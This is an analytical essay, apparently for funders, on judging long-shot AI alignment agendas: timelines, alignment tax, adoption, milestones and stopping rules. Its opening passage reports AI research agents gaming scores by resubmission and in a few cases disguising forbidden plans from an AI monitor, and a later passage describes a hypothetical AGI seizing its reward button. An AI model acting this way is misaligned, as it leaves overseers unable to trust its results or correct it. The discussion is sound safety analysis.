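A more basic objection is that the AI doing the research may be misaligned. Commenters on Nesov's post complained that he was relying on help from systems nobody can trust, and that AI capable of this much research might well pursue its own aims. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI monitor. None of these attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard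 to avoid detection, and a more determined one might have manipulated the tests.

An untrustworthy researcher can still supply a valid proof. But basing a reward function on an AI's new theory of human social instincts would require much more trust in that AI, which might be the kind of system the theory was supposed to make safe.

### A faster race

Automation also brings the deadline closer. In the model from the previous section, the chance of finishing in time depends only on the ratio between the speed of alignment research and the speed at which the deadline approaches. If AI triples both speeds, the chance stays the same.

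Take the research with ten fixed years, another 20 on average, and a deadline five years away on average. The table applies the speed-ups for agent foundations, assuming that they begin immediately and stay constant:

| Speed of the research | Speed of AI development | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 2.7% |
| 2.8 times as fast | Unchanged | 20% |
| 2.8 times as fast | Twice as fast | 6% |
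| 1.8 times as fast, because people check the work | Twice as fast | 2% |

A doubling in the speed of AI development is a plausible assumption, since METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. The last row is lower than the first, so automation could leave a concept-heavy agenda with worse odds than before. One reason to expect this imbalance, given by Bowkis and colleagues, is that researchers who make AI more capable can usually measure what they want to improve, while alignment researchers have to rely on proxies. Research on narrow guaranteed safe AI would still gain a great deal at 15 times its old speed.

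Automation also speeds up rival approaches. If ordinary safety research were 95% experiments and 5% concepts, the same invented speeds would make it about 23 times as fast. A long shot would have less risk left to remove, and the alternative uses of its funding would be better. However, Chen and colleagues admit that their agents need a benchmark, and that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have one. As research is automated, the case for long shots depends increasingly on these failures.

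Automation should also change which parts of an agenda a funder pays for first. At the speeds assumed above, three years of proof writing today would save a future AI about three weeks, while three years of successful conceptual work would save it 18 months. Jurkovic similarly advised researchers to delay projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering is cheap. Another commenter on Nesov's post argued that scientists studying ageing should start collecting data now if it takes a long time to collect, because AI can't speed that up. The same reasoning would favour early laboratory work on brain emulation, but only if it includes steps that people can usefully complete in advance, which the LessWrong memo on emulation largely denies.

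## Whether a successful agenda would be adopted

A result that works and arrives in time still has no effect if AI companies don't use it. The hypothetical $100 million programme had a 30% chance of persuading the leading developers to adopt its method. Whether 30% is reasonable depends mostly on how much more the safe method would cost them than the unsafe one, which varies enormously between agendas.

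### The alignment tax

Researchers call this extra cost the alignment tax. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Yudkowsky, and Christiano popularized the term. LessWrong's entry on the *alignment tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because much of the cost is developers' time, extra computing or lost performance rather than money. The tax can range from zero, in which case nobody has a reason to build the unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's performance.

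A funder should assess four obstacles to adoption separately. The safe system may cost more to run, do some tasks worse, or take longer to build. A company that already has a product also has to replace the tools, code and skills it developed around the old method.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he worked at OpenAI, Jan Leike suggests measuring lost capability and running cost on one scale, by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. He thought that even 10% might be too much in a competitive market, since customers who use models over the internet can easily switch. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people used those two, though Leike admits that the products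 also differed in other ways.

The tax can also be negative. Leike guesses that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings, cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as the GPT-3 model it started from. But on average, people preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Companies would have wanted that method even if they cared nothing about safety. It is much harder to persuade them to adopt a long shot, because it usually offers protection from a disaster that hasn't happened.

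*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets the safety tax vary with how capable the technology is. The tax might be high at one dangerous stage and then fall almost to nothing, or it might stay high for good. Showing that the tax is low on a small system is therefore weak evidence about the tax on a much more capable one.

### When developers would pay

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax*, Christiano describes two ways to deal with the tax: getting developers to accept it or making it smaller. Developers will adopt a safe method if the tax is below what they would accept voluntarily or what rules make them accept.

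Fines increase the amount a company is willing to pay for a safe method. Suppose the method would cost a company $1 billion a year, and the company would pay up to $300 million of that to protect its reputation. If the fine for not using the method is $2 billion but regulators have only a 20% chance of catching the company, the expected fine is $400 million. The company would then pay up to $700 million, which is less than the method costs, so it would break the law. If the chance of being caught were 40%, it would pay up to $1.1 billion and would comply.

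Companies that are racing would probably accept only a small alignment tax voluntarily. Before a disaster, they can easily imagine a faster rival beating them, or the precautions turning out to be unnecessary. They also have to accept the tax more or less together. If five companies could each cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent 80% chance of adopting the safe method, all five adopt it only about a third of the time.

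*Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) proposes avoiding this problem by using expensive, very safe systems only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If those tasks make up 1% of a company's computing costs and the safe system costs ten times as much, the overall tax is 9%, just under the level that worried Leike. If the system costs a hundred times as much, the tax is 99%. The proposal also requires knowing in advance which tasks are dangerous. That is feasible for DNA synthesis or running a power station, but an AI with bad motives could do harm during a task classed as routine.

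Companies might also accept a large tax on AI that they use for alignment research, because that AI doesn't have to compete for customers. In Leike's example, the research would cost 1% as much as developing the next system. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a company could afford. AI companies might therefore use some long shots internally long before anyone could sell them.

### The price of an emulated person

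Whole brain emulation has the highest running cost of any of the agendas. The LessWrong memo that estimated how long emulation would take also estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or the equivalent in newer chips, with 20,000 as the central figure. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost about $40,000 an hour.

Memory is the main constraint. Even after compression, the model would have to hold 1 to 3.5 million gigabytes describing the brain's connections, and an H100 chip holds 80. The emulation would also run at no more than about five times human speed. It advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 microseconds per step, but simulating the neurons alone takes about 11.

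The table shows what the same $40,000 could buy instead:

| Use of $40,000 | What it buys |
|---|---|
| One emulation for an hour | 1–5 hours of one person's work |
| Senior professionals at $200 an hour | 200 hours of work |
| Frontier models using 8–16 chips each | 1,250–2,500 copies for an hour |
| Future models using 100 chips each | 200 copies for an hour |

An emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much as hiring a living professional. For a 2,000-word memo, it costs roughly a million times as much as a frontier model, far beyond even the tax Leike would accept for alignment research.

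These figures depend on several assumptions. The memo's estimate is based on fairly detailed neurons, and nobody knows whether an emulation needs that much detail. Leaving out the weakest connections might save more memory than the central estimate allows. If the price of computing halved every two years, an emulation would become as cheap as a professional in about 11 to 15 years. The largest saving would come from training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. One estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's cognitive work is up to a thousand times lower than the memo's figure, which would bring the price down to about $40 an hour if the memory needed fell by as much. But the smaller network might lose the traits that made the person trustworthy, and ordinary AI would keep getting cheaper too.

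Emulations are therefore very unlikely to compete for general work. A few might still be affordable for decisions that call for a particular person's judgement. Running one for a year would cost about $350 million, which a government or a large AI company could pay. It would also need a volunteer, since scanning destroys the brain, and good evidence that the copy had kept the volunteer's character. The memo's author suspects that early emulations might be effectively drunk or insane, and notes that developers can inspect and test an AI system much more thoroughly than a person. A developer could reasonably decide against using an emulation even if somebody else paid for the chips.

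### Who would accept a guarantee

The tax on guaranteed safe AI depends on the task. ARIA's programme aims to model systems that combine software, physical machinery, chance and neural networks. A specification might cap the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This approach could suit electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trial design, where Ammann expects benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Operators may refuse to let an AI run a grid without such a guarantee, so the guarantee could create a market and make the tax negative.

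Because the method excludes open-ended products such as chatbots, companies may adopt it first where it threatens their business least. An AI company could sell a verified grid controller while training an unverified general agent. The grid would be safer, but most of the risk that the agenda was meant to remove would remain. The ten-point reduction in risk depends on developers using the method for their most dangerous systems, so a funder shouldn't combine it with a high chance of adoption based on the appeal of the grid product.

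ARIA originally planned to demonstrate AI doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to use the demonstration to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, wrote that timely international consensus on the method "has become less likely", and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. She directs the programme and has strong reasons to want the original plan to work, so her judgement should considerably lower a funder's estimate of the chance of adoption.

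She also stresses that a proof is useful only to the extent that people are willing to act on it. A regulator would have to trust the specification and confirm that the proof applies to the system a company is actually running, perhaps without seeing the company's trade secrets. These are partly technical problems, and ARIA is working on them. If researchers solve them, guaranteed safe AI would have an advantage over most other agendas, because an inspector could check whether a company had complied.

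### Readable systems and general agents

A cognitive emulation system would have to compete with agents that accept a vague request and work out the steps themselves. Conjecture's plan ruled out autonomous agents, so someone would have to design a workflow before the system could do a new kind of task. A bank handling a million similar loan applications could use one workflow for all of them, and might like being able to explain each decision. Someone who wants help with a different problem every hour would find a general agent far more convenient.

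Better AI could cut the labour by writing the workflows, though people would still have to read them. It would not recover the lost capability if some skills can't be broken into readable steps. The limits that make the system safe also make it harder to sell, since customers who want superhuman performance will go to a company that doesn't impose them.

Conjecture wanted to use its systems for alignment research, where a large running cost matters less. This fits Leike's argument well if the systems can do the research. Paying for ten times as much computing won't help if the research depends on intuitions nobody knows how to write down. Cognitive emulation might be adopted for the more routine parts, such as building and running experiments, with people or less readable AI supplying the ideas.

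### Reward functions and profit

Brain-like AGI safety could have the lowest alignment tax of any agenda. If someone has already published a good reward function, developers could copy it at almost no cost, as long as it doesn't need an elaborate training environment or make the AI less useful.

A successful alignment method may be harder to find in time than to get adopted. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates methods for training AI to have human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not on date (being ready in time), because they are probably harder to get right than other proposals.

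Byrnes doubts that companies will ever have an immediate commercial reason to do the most important research. He explains why in *Reward button alignment*. He imagines connecting a brain-like AGI's reward function to a physical button. After a few presses, the AGI wants more, much as an addict wants another dose. Its owner could then give it $100,000 and promise to press the button if it turns the money into $1 billion. Before pressing it, the owner would wait a year while lawyers and accountants looked for anything illegal or suspicious.

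The AGI can do this well without good values, as long as it wants the button pressed and can't get it pressed any other way. Byrnes thinks companies could make trillions of dollars like this before an AGI seized the button. He calls the plan terrible, but expects people to find it tempting.

One commenter thought that reward-seeking AI might even be easier to manage for a while, because it could have less reason to scheme for distant goals. If so, companies would have evidence that the crude method was working up until it failed.

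Byrnes's argument is mainly about who will do the research, and it gives philanthropists a good reason to fund that research. It is a weaker reason to doubt adoption, because a company that won't spend years looking for a better reward function might still use one that is free. But the company would have to see a reason to replace a profitable system before that system became too powerful to change. A safer reward function that was even slightly less profitable could go unused.

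### The dispute over agent foundations

In an online discussion of a grant to PIBBSS, a nonprofit that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, one commenter raised a similar worry about agent foundations. The commenter argued that the leading approaches to alignment rely on a slow takeoff, in which AI improves gradually enough after reaching roughly human level for people to find and fix problems. Because these approaches are much easier than methods that would also work in a fast takeoff, the commenter thought developers would probably use them even if agent foundations succeeded. A slow takeoff would then probably turn out fine, but a fast one would be fatal.

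The commenter saw two ways this could be wrong. Researchers might find strong enough evidence of a fast takeoff to make the leading companies pause or change their plans. Or agent foundations might produce a method so good that companies would prefer it even in a slow takeoff. The commenter thought both were unlikely, but added that work can be worth doing even if it is unlikely to succeed.

The grantmaker replied that takeoff speed mattered less to the decision than how soon AGI would arrive. Agent foundations seemed most useful in two scenarios. In the first, AI progress stalled for years. In the second, developers built moderately capable aligned systems, governments then imposed a moratorium on superintelligence, and the systems worked on alignment during it. In that case, existing theory would help people judge the systems' work.

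The commenter found the moratorium case the most persuasive, but asked why anyone should start slow work before knowing there would be time for it. Building human expertise early might be worthwhile, depending on how much of the remaining work needed new concepts and how quickly people would lose the ability to follow it. The commenter thought both questions were very hard to answer.

Estimates that use a single probability of adoption can seriously overstate the value of a long shot, which only matters where easier methods would have failed. Suppose easier methods work 70% of the time. Developers adopt the theory in 40% of those cases, because they have time to spare, but in only 6.7% of the cases where easier methods fail, because they are in a hurry and don't realise they need it. The average chance of adoption is 30%, as in the original example. But the chance that easier methods fail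 and developers adopt the theory is only 2%, not the 9% a funder would get by multiplying the two averages. The programme would be worth less than a quarter of the original estimate.

### Adoption after a law or a disaster

Advocates can reply that a pause, regulation, liability or a visible disaster could change companies' present incentives. This is plausible, but each of these changes would help some agendas more than others.

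A pause gives companies time to switch to a new alignment method without losing ground to rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed and put in place adequate safeguards. It acknowledges that governments will not agree to this right away, and describes stages that could lead up to it. It also acknowledges that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarianism. Adoption would be close to automatic if governments made a working alignment method a condition for ending the pause, but if the pause simply expired, companies that adopted one would face the same competitive disadvantage as before.

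Regulators need requirements that inspectors can check. A law could require a DNA synthesis machine to carry a proof that it makes only approved sequences, but it's hard to see how a law could require an AI to have sound motives while experts disagree about how to recognise them. Regulation therefore favours guaranteed safe AI over agent foundations, at least until agent foundations produces a test for sound motives.

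Liability works best for harms that a company could afford to pay for. If a company worth $1 trillion ran a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $1 trillion. The company's expected payment would be at most $10 billion, because a court can't take more than the company has. After an extinction there would be no court. Liability could still encourage companies to prevent smaller accidents, but it would encourage them to adopt a long-shot method only if that method also prevented those accidents.

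A disaster might persuade companies and governments more quickly than any argument. It would have to be bad enough to alarm them, mild enough to recover from, and early enough to leave time for a response. Even then, companies would probably choose the quickest fix that satisfied the public. An agenda with a finished design could benefit, but if it still lacked its central idea, the money might go to better testing instead.

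### Counting the moratorium

Some agendas seem to have little chance without a moratorium. Researchers can assume one in their plans, just as they can assume a late deadline, but a funder has to include its probability when valuing the agenda.

Take an agenda that has a 20% chance of succeeding, arriving in time and winning adoption if there is a moratorium, and a 0.5% chance if there isn't. If the chance of a moratorium is 10%, the overall chance is

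0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 2.45%

Someone who assumed the moratorium would overestimate the agenda's chances about eightfold.

The opposite mistake is to count the moratorium twice. It affects both whether the work is finished in time and whether developers adopt it, so a sceptic might reduce each probability tenfold and end up with an estimate roughly ten times too low. Treating the cases with and without a moratorium separately, as in the calculation above, avoids this.

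The agenda deserves some credit if it makes a moratorium more likely. Governments might be more willing to stop AI development if they saw a credible plan for how researchers would use the time. An advocate of the agenda should give evidence for this effect, which is probably small for work that few people outside the field have heard of.

Political and technical work can also make each other more valuable. In this example, raising the chance of a moratorium from 10% to 11% adds about 0.2 percentage points to the agenda's overall chance of success, and so does raising its chance of success under a moratorium from 20% to 22%. A funder who could buy either improvement for the same price should choose the first, because a moratorium would also give every other safety agenda more time.

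## How to tell whether a long shot is making progress

A funder can revise their first estimate of an agenda's chances as the research produces evidence. It may take many years to find out whether the agenda works, so until then the funder has to rely on milestones. A milestone is an intermediate result that is more likely if the agenda will eventually succeed than if it will not.

### What a milestone is worth

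Suppose 1,000 agendas each have a 2% chance of technical success, so that about 20 will succeed and 980 will fail. Suppose also that 80% of the agendas that will succeed reach a certain milestone, as do 30% of those that will fail (both figures are invented). Then 16 future successes and 294 future failures reach the milestone. Since 16 of these 310 agendas will succeed, reaching the milestone raises an agenda's chance of success from 2% to about 5.2%. Only four of the 690 that miss it will succeed, so missing it lowers the chance to about 0.6%.

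The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, is

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the agenda will succeed) / P(result if it will fail)

The last part is a ratio, here 80/30 or about 2.7. The table applies the rule to three invented milestones, starting from 2% each time:

| Milestone | Likely if the agenda will succeed | Likely if it will fail | Chance after reaching it | Chance after missing it |
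|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 95% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 80% | 30% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Hard | 40% | 2% | 29% | 1.2% |

Nearly every funded programme publishes papers, hires people and holds workshops, so a funder learns almost nothing when a long shot does these things. A programme that can't do them is probably in trouble, but this is rare. Reaching a hard milestone is very good news, but missing one is only mildly discouraging because even most agendas that eventually succeed would miss it.

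Guessing how likely the result would be if the agenda were going to fail takes the most judgement. If the 30% in the example should have been 60%, reaching the milestone raises the agenda's chance of success only to 2.6%. Funders should write down how likely the result is if the agenda will succeed and if it will fail before the result arrives, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a success was surprising.

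Several milestones can add up to a strong case. Three independent results like the moderate one would raise a probability of 2% to about 28%. But three papers that develop the same idea will tend to be right or wrong together, in which case the later ones add little evidence.

### The ladder of brains

Whole brain emulation has the clearest sequence of milestones, because researchers can try emulating small brains before large ones. The usual order is the worm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly, a young zebrafish and the mouse. A fly has about 500 times as many neurons as the worm, a mouse about 500 times as many as a fly, and a person about 1,200 times as many as a mouse.

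| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | All of it | Incomplete | Models with realistic wiring, but no faithful emulation |
| Fruit fly | About 150,000 | The whole brain | Incomplete | Models with realistic wiring, but no faithful emulation |
| Young zebrafish | Under 1 million | Partly | Much of the brain, but too slowly to catch individual signals | Parts of the brain |
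| Mouse | About 75 million | Small pieces | Small samples | Parts of the brain |

Researchers published the wiring diagram of the worm, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986. Four decades later nobody has faithfully emulated it, so a complete map was a much weaker milestone than it may have seemed. But few people were trying, and they lacked the data, so the failure counts less against the agenda than it appears to. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, compares the available data to a few minutes of blurry black-and-white film covering barely 1% of the scene.

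Researchers' capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, according to the summary. At that rate, a 500-fold increase, like the one from a fly's neuron count to a mouse's, would take nearly 40 years. Money and AI might speed this up, but data collection would improve whether or not emulation is possible. Researchers most need to know whether a model built from that data behaves like the animal. In the summary's comparison of 12 landmark simulations, the models reproduce connections well, but their builders have done little to check them against behaviour.

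It suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A good emulation would be a clear milestone, particularly if researchers built it from one fly's structure and it predicted recordings they had kept back. It still wouldn't settle whether a human brain can be emulated, since even a mouse's brain has 10,000 times the volume of a fly's and researchers would probably have to extrapolate from partial recordings.

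The field still lacks standard tests, which the summary lists among projects starting at about $100,000, roughly a thousandth of the cost of trying to emulate an insect. It would make sense to fund the tests first, because otherwise the team that builds the emulation will also decide whether it has succeeded.

### Larger proofs and better models

Researchers can show progress on guaranteed safe AI by verifying systems that are larger or wider in scope. AI now writes proofs so well that somebody will probably verify a program ten times the size of the seL4 microkernel, even if nobody ever learns to model the physical world accurately enough for the broad agenda to succeed. Suppose the chance of someone verifying such a program is 99% if the agenda will succeed and 95% if it will fail. A funder who gave the agenda a 2% chance of success should then raise that to only about 2.1% after seeing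 the program verified.

A stronger milestone would be an AI controller for part of a real electricity grid, with a proof that it respects the load limits and a year of records showing that the grid stayed within the model's predictions. This would test the world model, which critics such as Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds consider the weakest part of the plan. If this milestone is 60% likely in the worlds where the agenda succeeds and 5% likely in the others (these figures are also invented), reaching it would raise the agenda's chance of success from 2% to about 20%.

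However, researchers can always get a proof by choosing an easier specification. A funder could guard against this by paying an outside team to look for harm that the specification allows, much as hackers attacked the quadcopter in DARPA's HACMS programme.

### A year of conceptual work

Byrnes has no system that an outside team could attack. To keep his spirits up during 2025, he listed things he thought he had learned since the year before. He says the list became quite long, but he compares the year to wading through waist-deep mud and says he ended it still in the mud, though in a noticeably different part.

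A long list is an easy milestone, since almost any hard-working researcher could produce one about almost any subject. Its value depends on what the entries change. For example, Byrnes says seeing his two plans as points on one spectrum didn't really help him. He is proudest of his progress in understanding how a reward function can produce an AI that doesn't ruthlessly pursue a single aim. He isn't sure he still agrees with everything he wrote about how an AI's desires might change as it learns.

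The way others responded to the work is better evidence. A colleague found a critical mistake in an early draft about human social drives, which led Byrnes to rethink and rewrite it completely. This shows that the ideas are definite enough for someone else to find mistakes in them, though they may still not lead to a safe reward function.

Byrnes has also said that he next wants to find out what would happen if somebody built an AGI with something like human social instincts. A convincing answer would be a useful milestone, even if it showed that such an AGI would be dangerous, because he would then know whether to keep working on one of his two plans.

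### The argument over agent foundations

Byrnes can at least check some of his ideas against neuroscience. Critics of agent foundations say that the field has no comparable check. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) replies to people who ask what experiments the field plans to do. He wants to understand agents in the real world, but he works by reading mathematics, thinking and proving theorems, and has never felt that he needed to do an experiment next. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks current AI systems don't show the behaviour he wants to explain. In his view, researchers already have enough information about agents and need to understand it better. His model is Alan Turing, who developed a theory of computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

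An anonymous commenter who does not work in AI safety disagreed with the post, arguing that people and current AI models are both agents to some extent, and that experiments on the models are cheap. A theory that applies to neither may not apply to the first dangerous AI systems, which could be just as messy. The commenter also argued that people remember the few elegant pieces of mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the vast majority that never did, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory.

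Another critic compared the field to string theory and asked to see any predictions about current or near-future systems. Altair answered that he is trying to develop a theory that makes such predictions. One participant offered as an example his prediction that language models, without extra training, would be fairly good at predicting data from a theoretical source that favours simple computer programs. An experiment apparently confirmed it. That is a real prediction, but it does not yet show which AI designs keep their goals.

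A defender of the field pointed out that many important ideas in science began with philosophical or mathematical thinking, including parts of relativity and information theory. The defender added that most experiments fail too, so a high failure rate is no reason to dismiss theory. The anonymous commenter replied that those ideas became reliable only after scientists tested them against experiments and threw out the bad ones.

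The defence is a good reason to let some people work without experiments, but it gives a funder no way to tell whether they are making progress. Altair's comparison also leaves out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question the mathematician David Hilbert had already posed, about whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of formal logic are valid. Other mathematicians could therefore tell that Turing had succeeded. Agent foundations has few questions that precise, and *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a response to Altair, says that people haven't even settled what kind of field it is.

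### Beating random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to set a clear test for its theoretical work. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says the organisation previously had no particular benchmark for judging its progress. Its new benchmark is random sampling, the usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour. Researchers run the network on many random inputs and average the results. ARC conjectures that for any type of network, some method based on the network's internal structure can be at least as accurate as sampling in about the same computing time. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

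ARC's first version of the principle was easy to satisfy because it let the method use a short explanation of the network, and that explanation could simply have contained the answer. In the current version, the method must do well on average across many randomly chosen questions about the network.

A low error can mislead too. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero is already very accurate for a very rare event. If a lock opens on one combination in a million, guessing that a random combination has zero chance of opening it gives a squared error of one in a trillion. That is 1,000 times smaller than the average squared error of an estimate based on trying 1,000 random combinations. ARC's principle rules out always guessing zero because the method has to match sampling's accuracy however many samples are taken.

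Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report the main result so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied simple layered networks with random weights. Their method describes the signals in each layer by their cumulants (averages, correlations and more complicated statistics of the same kind) and calculates how the next layer changes them. It runs no inputs through the network. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

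This is a good milestone, because the method could have lost and outsiders can check the proof. ARC then took a bigger risk by launching a public contest with the company AIcrowd, open to any method, and saying it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. In Phase 1, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's summary written with AI help, reports that the advantage of one of ARC's methods fell from 46-fold with four layers to 1.3-fold with 32.

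ARC had already said that its methods broke down in deep networks, so this is only moderate evidence against its approach. For Phase 2, which had a deadline of 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like ARC's. Wu and colleagues suspect that their method's error depends on the number of layers divided by the number of neurons per layer. That ratio was 4/256 in their successful experiment and 32/256 in Phase 1. Phase 2 uses 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which brings the ratio back to 4/256. A win for ARC's approach in Phase 2 would therefore be weaker evidence than a win in Phase 1 would have been. No contest could completely refute the prediction, because it concerns the best possible algorithms, not the best ones contestants find.

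The networks that matter for safety are trained, but ARC doesn't expect its cumulant method to work even on a two-layer network whose second layer has been trained. It is developing another approach for that case. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers says that the organisation doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which a method has to use the structure that training creates. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC also hopes to detect when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons, but he says nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined conjecture. ARC has shown that theory can have a testable target, but so far only for the part of its plan that is furthest from real AI systems.

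### The monkey and the pedestal

Researchers often do the easy parts of a project first. Astro Teller, who has led X, Alphabet's laboratory for ambitious inventions, illustrates this with a team that wants to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. The team is tempted to start with the pedestal, because it can finish one quickly and show it to the boss. Teller advises starting with the monkey, because everyone already knows that people can build pedestals, and this one will be useless if the monkey never learns to speak.

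Finishing the easy part of a project, which Teller calls the pedestal, is about equally likely whether or not the project will succeed, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate. In guaranteed safe AI, a very long proof about software can be a pedestal, while the hard part, Teller's monkey, is a trustworthy model of the physical world. Byrnes seems to have followed Teller's advice to tackle the hard part first. He found neuroscience easier and more satisfying than alignment, but stopped concentrating on it in 2025 because he thought working directly on alignment would help more.

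ARC's work on random networks is harder to classify. ARC is betting that it can find good methods for random networks and then adapt them to each step of training. The work counts as early progress on the hard part of the problem if that succeeds, but mostly as progress on an easier part if training creates structure that needs completely different methods. ARC could find out with fairly few resources by working more on very small trained networks, and at least one reader asked it to add them to the contest.

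### Milestones that funders can read

Funders prefer results they can understand. Coefficient Giving's demand for readable outputs protects it from vague proposals, but it also encourages researchers to choose work that will look good in a report. Altair says he could think of experiments that sound related to agent foundations, but that they would only tick a box on a form. A funder who insisted on experiments might learn nothing about the theory from them.

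Even a well-designed score can draw effort away from the original problem. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, participants in Phase 1 of ARC's contest studied how the scoring system counted each operation. Some worked out that the organisers had probably calculated the reference answers from about a billion samples. The leading entries were so close to those answers that it was hard to tell whether they were estimating the true average or matching the errors in the organisers' estimate.

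The leading contestants had also published nothing about their methods. One contestant found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than his, and nearly all of them had no public explanation. A funder who looked only at the scores would see rapid progress but might not learn an idea that anyone could use on a trained network. ARC partly addressed this by offering a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea described in a technical report.

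### The confidence of insiders

When a funder can't judge the results, asking the people who know the field best will tend to produce optimistic answers, because people who think an agenda is hopeless rarely join it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people consider an agenda. 950 give it a 1% chance, 50 give it a 40% chance, and only those 50 go to work on it. The average in a survey of the field would be 40%, while the average among everyone who considered the agenda would be about 3%.

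Ignoring the insiders would also be wrong, because they may have noticed something that others missed. But insiders of different agendas can't all be right about one another. Byrnes's impression is that practically everyone working on safe AGI, himself included, thinks many of the others' projects would make matters worse if they succeeded.

A funder can learn more from a researcher's change of mind than from steady confidence. In the ARC post, one researcher says that in 2025 the organisation made conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. That is mildly encouraging, but he is also recruiting for the organisation. Byrnes's conclusion that both of his plans have severe problems counts for more, since he had every reason to hope they would work.

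### The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the 1970s, devised a set of questions for proposed research programmes that the agency still uses. They can be paraphrased as follows:

- What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
- How do people do it today, and what limits them?
- What is new about your approach, and why should it work?
- Who would benefit, and how much difference would it make?
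- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it has succeeded?

These questions suit agendas that are close to engineering. A team developing a DNA synthesis machine that makes only approved sequences could answer all of them in a page or two, and the final test could be to have hackers try to make the machine produce anything else. A brain emulation team could answer most of the questions for a fly, but its answers about cost and time for a human brain would be guesses.

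Researchers in agent foundations can explain what they want to do and why it would matter, but they can't say with much confidence what it will cost or when they will finish. They also struggle to set tests of their progress, because a theorist who knew exactly what the right definition of a goal had to satisfy might already have done most of the work of finding it. If a funder demands dates anyway, the theorist will probably promise theorems that are easy to schedule and put off the hardest part of the problem.

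The funder can instead decide in advance what would count as progress, without setting a date for it. In the 1930s, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church defined computation in very different ways, and the two definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. That agreement was strong evidence that they had found the right concept, and it required no experiment. A similar test for agent foundations is whether groups working separately arrive at equivalent definitions of an agent. Another is whether a proposed definition sorts awkward cases, such as a thermostat, a chess program and a language model, in a way that explains something people can then check. Theorists should also be able to name a result that would count against their approach, as the ARC researcher did.

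## When to stop funding a long shot

A milestone is useful to a funder only if missing it can change what they do next. Researchers who have spent years on an agenda can usually explain a disappointing result, and the person who approved the grant has an incentive to accept the explanation. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a funder ends or redirects a programme, and it makes a failure harder to explain away. For a verified grid controller, funding might end after a year unless the researchers' model has predicted, within an agreed margin, grid records they had never seen.

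### Four reasons to stop

The most obvious reason to stop is that the idea has failed, but funders can also have good reasons to drop work that is going well. The deadline may have moved so close that the results would come too late. Another group may be about to do the same work, which raises the agenda's chance of success but means the grant adds little to that chance. Or funders may have found a better use for the money.

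| Reason | What has changed | What would justify starting again |
|---|---|---|
| The idea failed | Technical success is less likely | A new idea that deals with that particular failure |
| The deadline moved | The results would probably come too late | A pause in AI development, or later forecasts |
| Someone else will do it anyway | The grant makes less difference | The other group drops the work or keeps it secret |
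| A better use appeared | Other projects do more with the same money | The better projects have all the money they can use |

Funders should record whether they dropped a theory because it failed or because the deadline moved closer. If the deadline was the reason but everyone else assumes the theory was wrong, nobody will return to it when governments agree to a pause. It is also tempting to blame the deadline when a theory has failed, because then nobody has to admit a mistake.

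### Paying in stages

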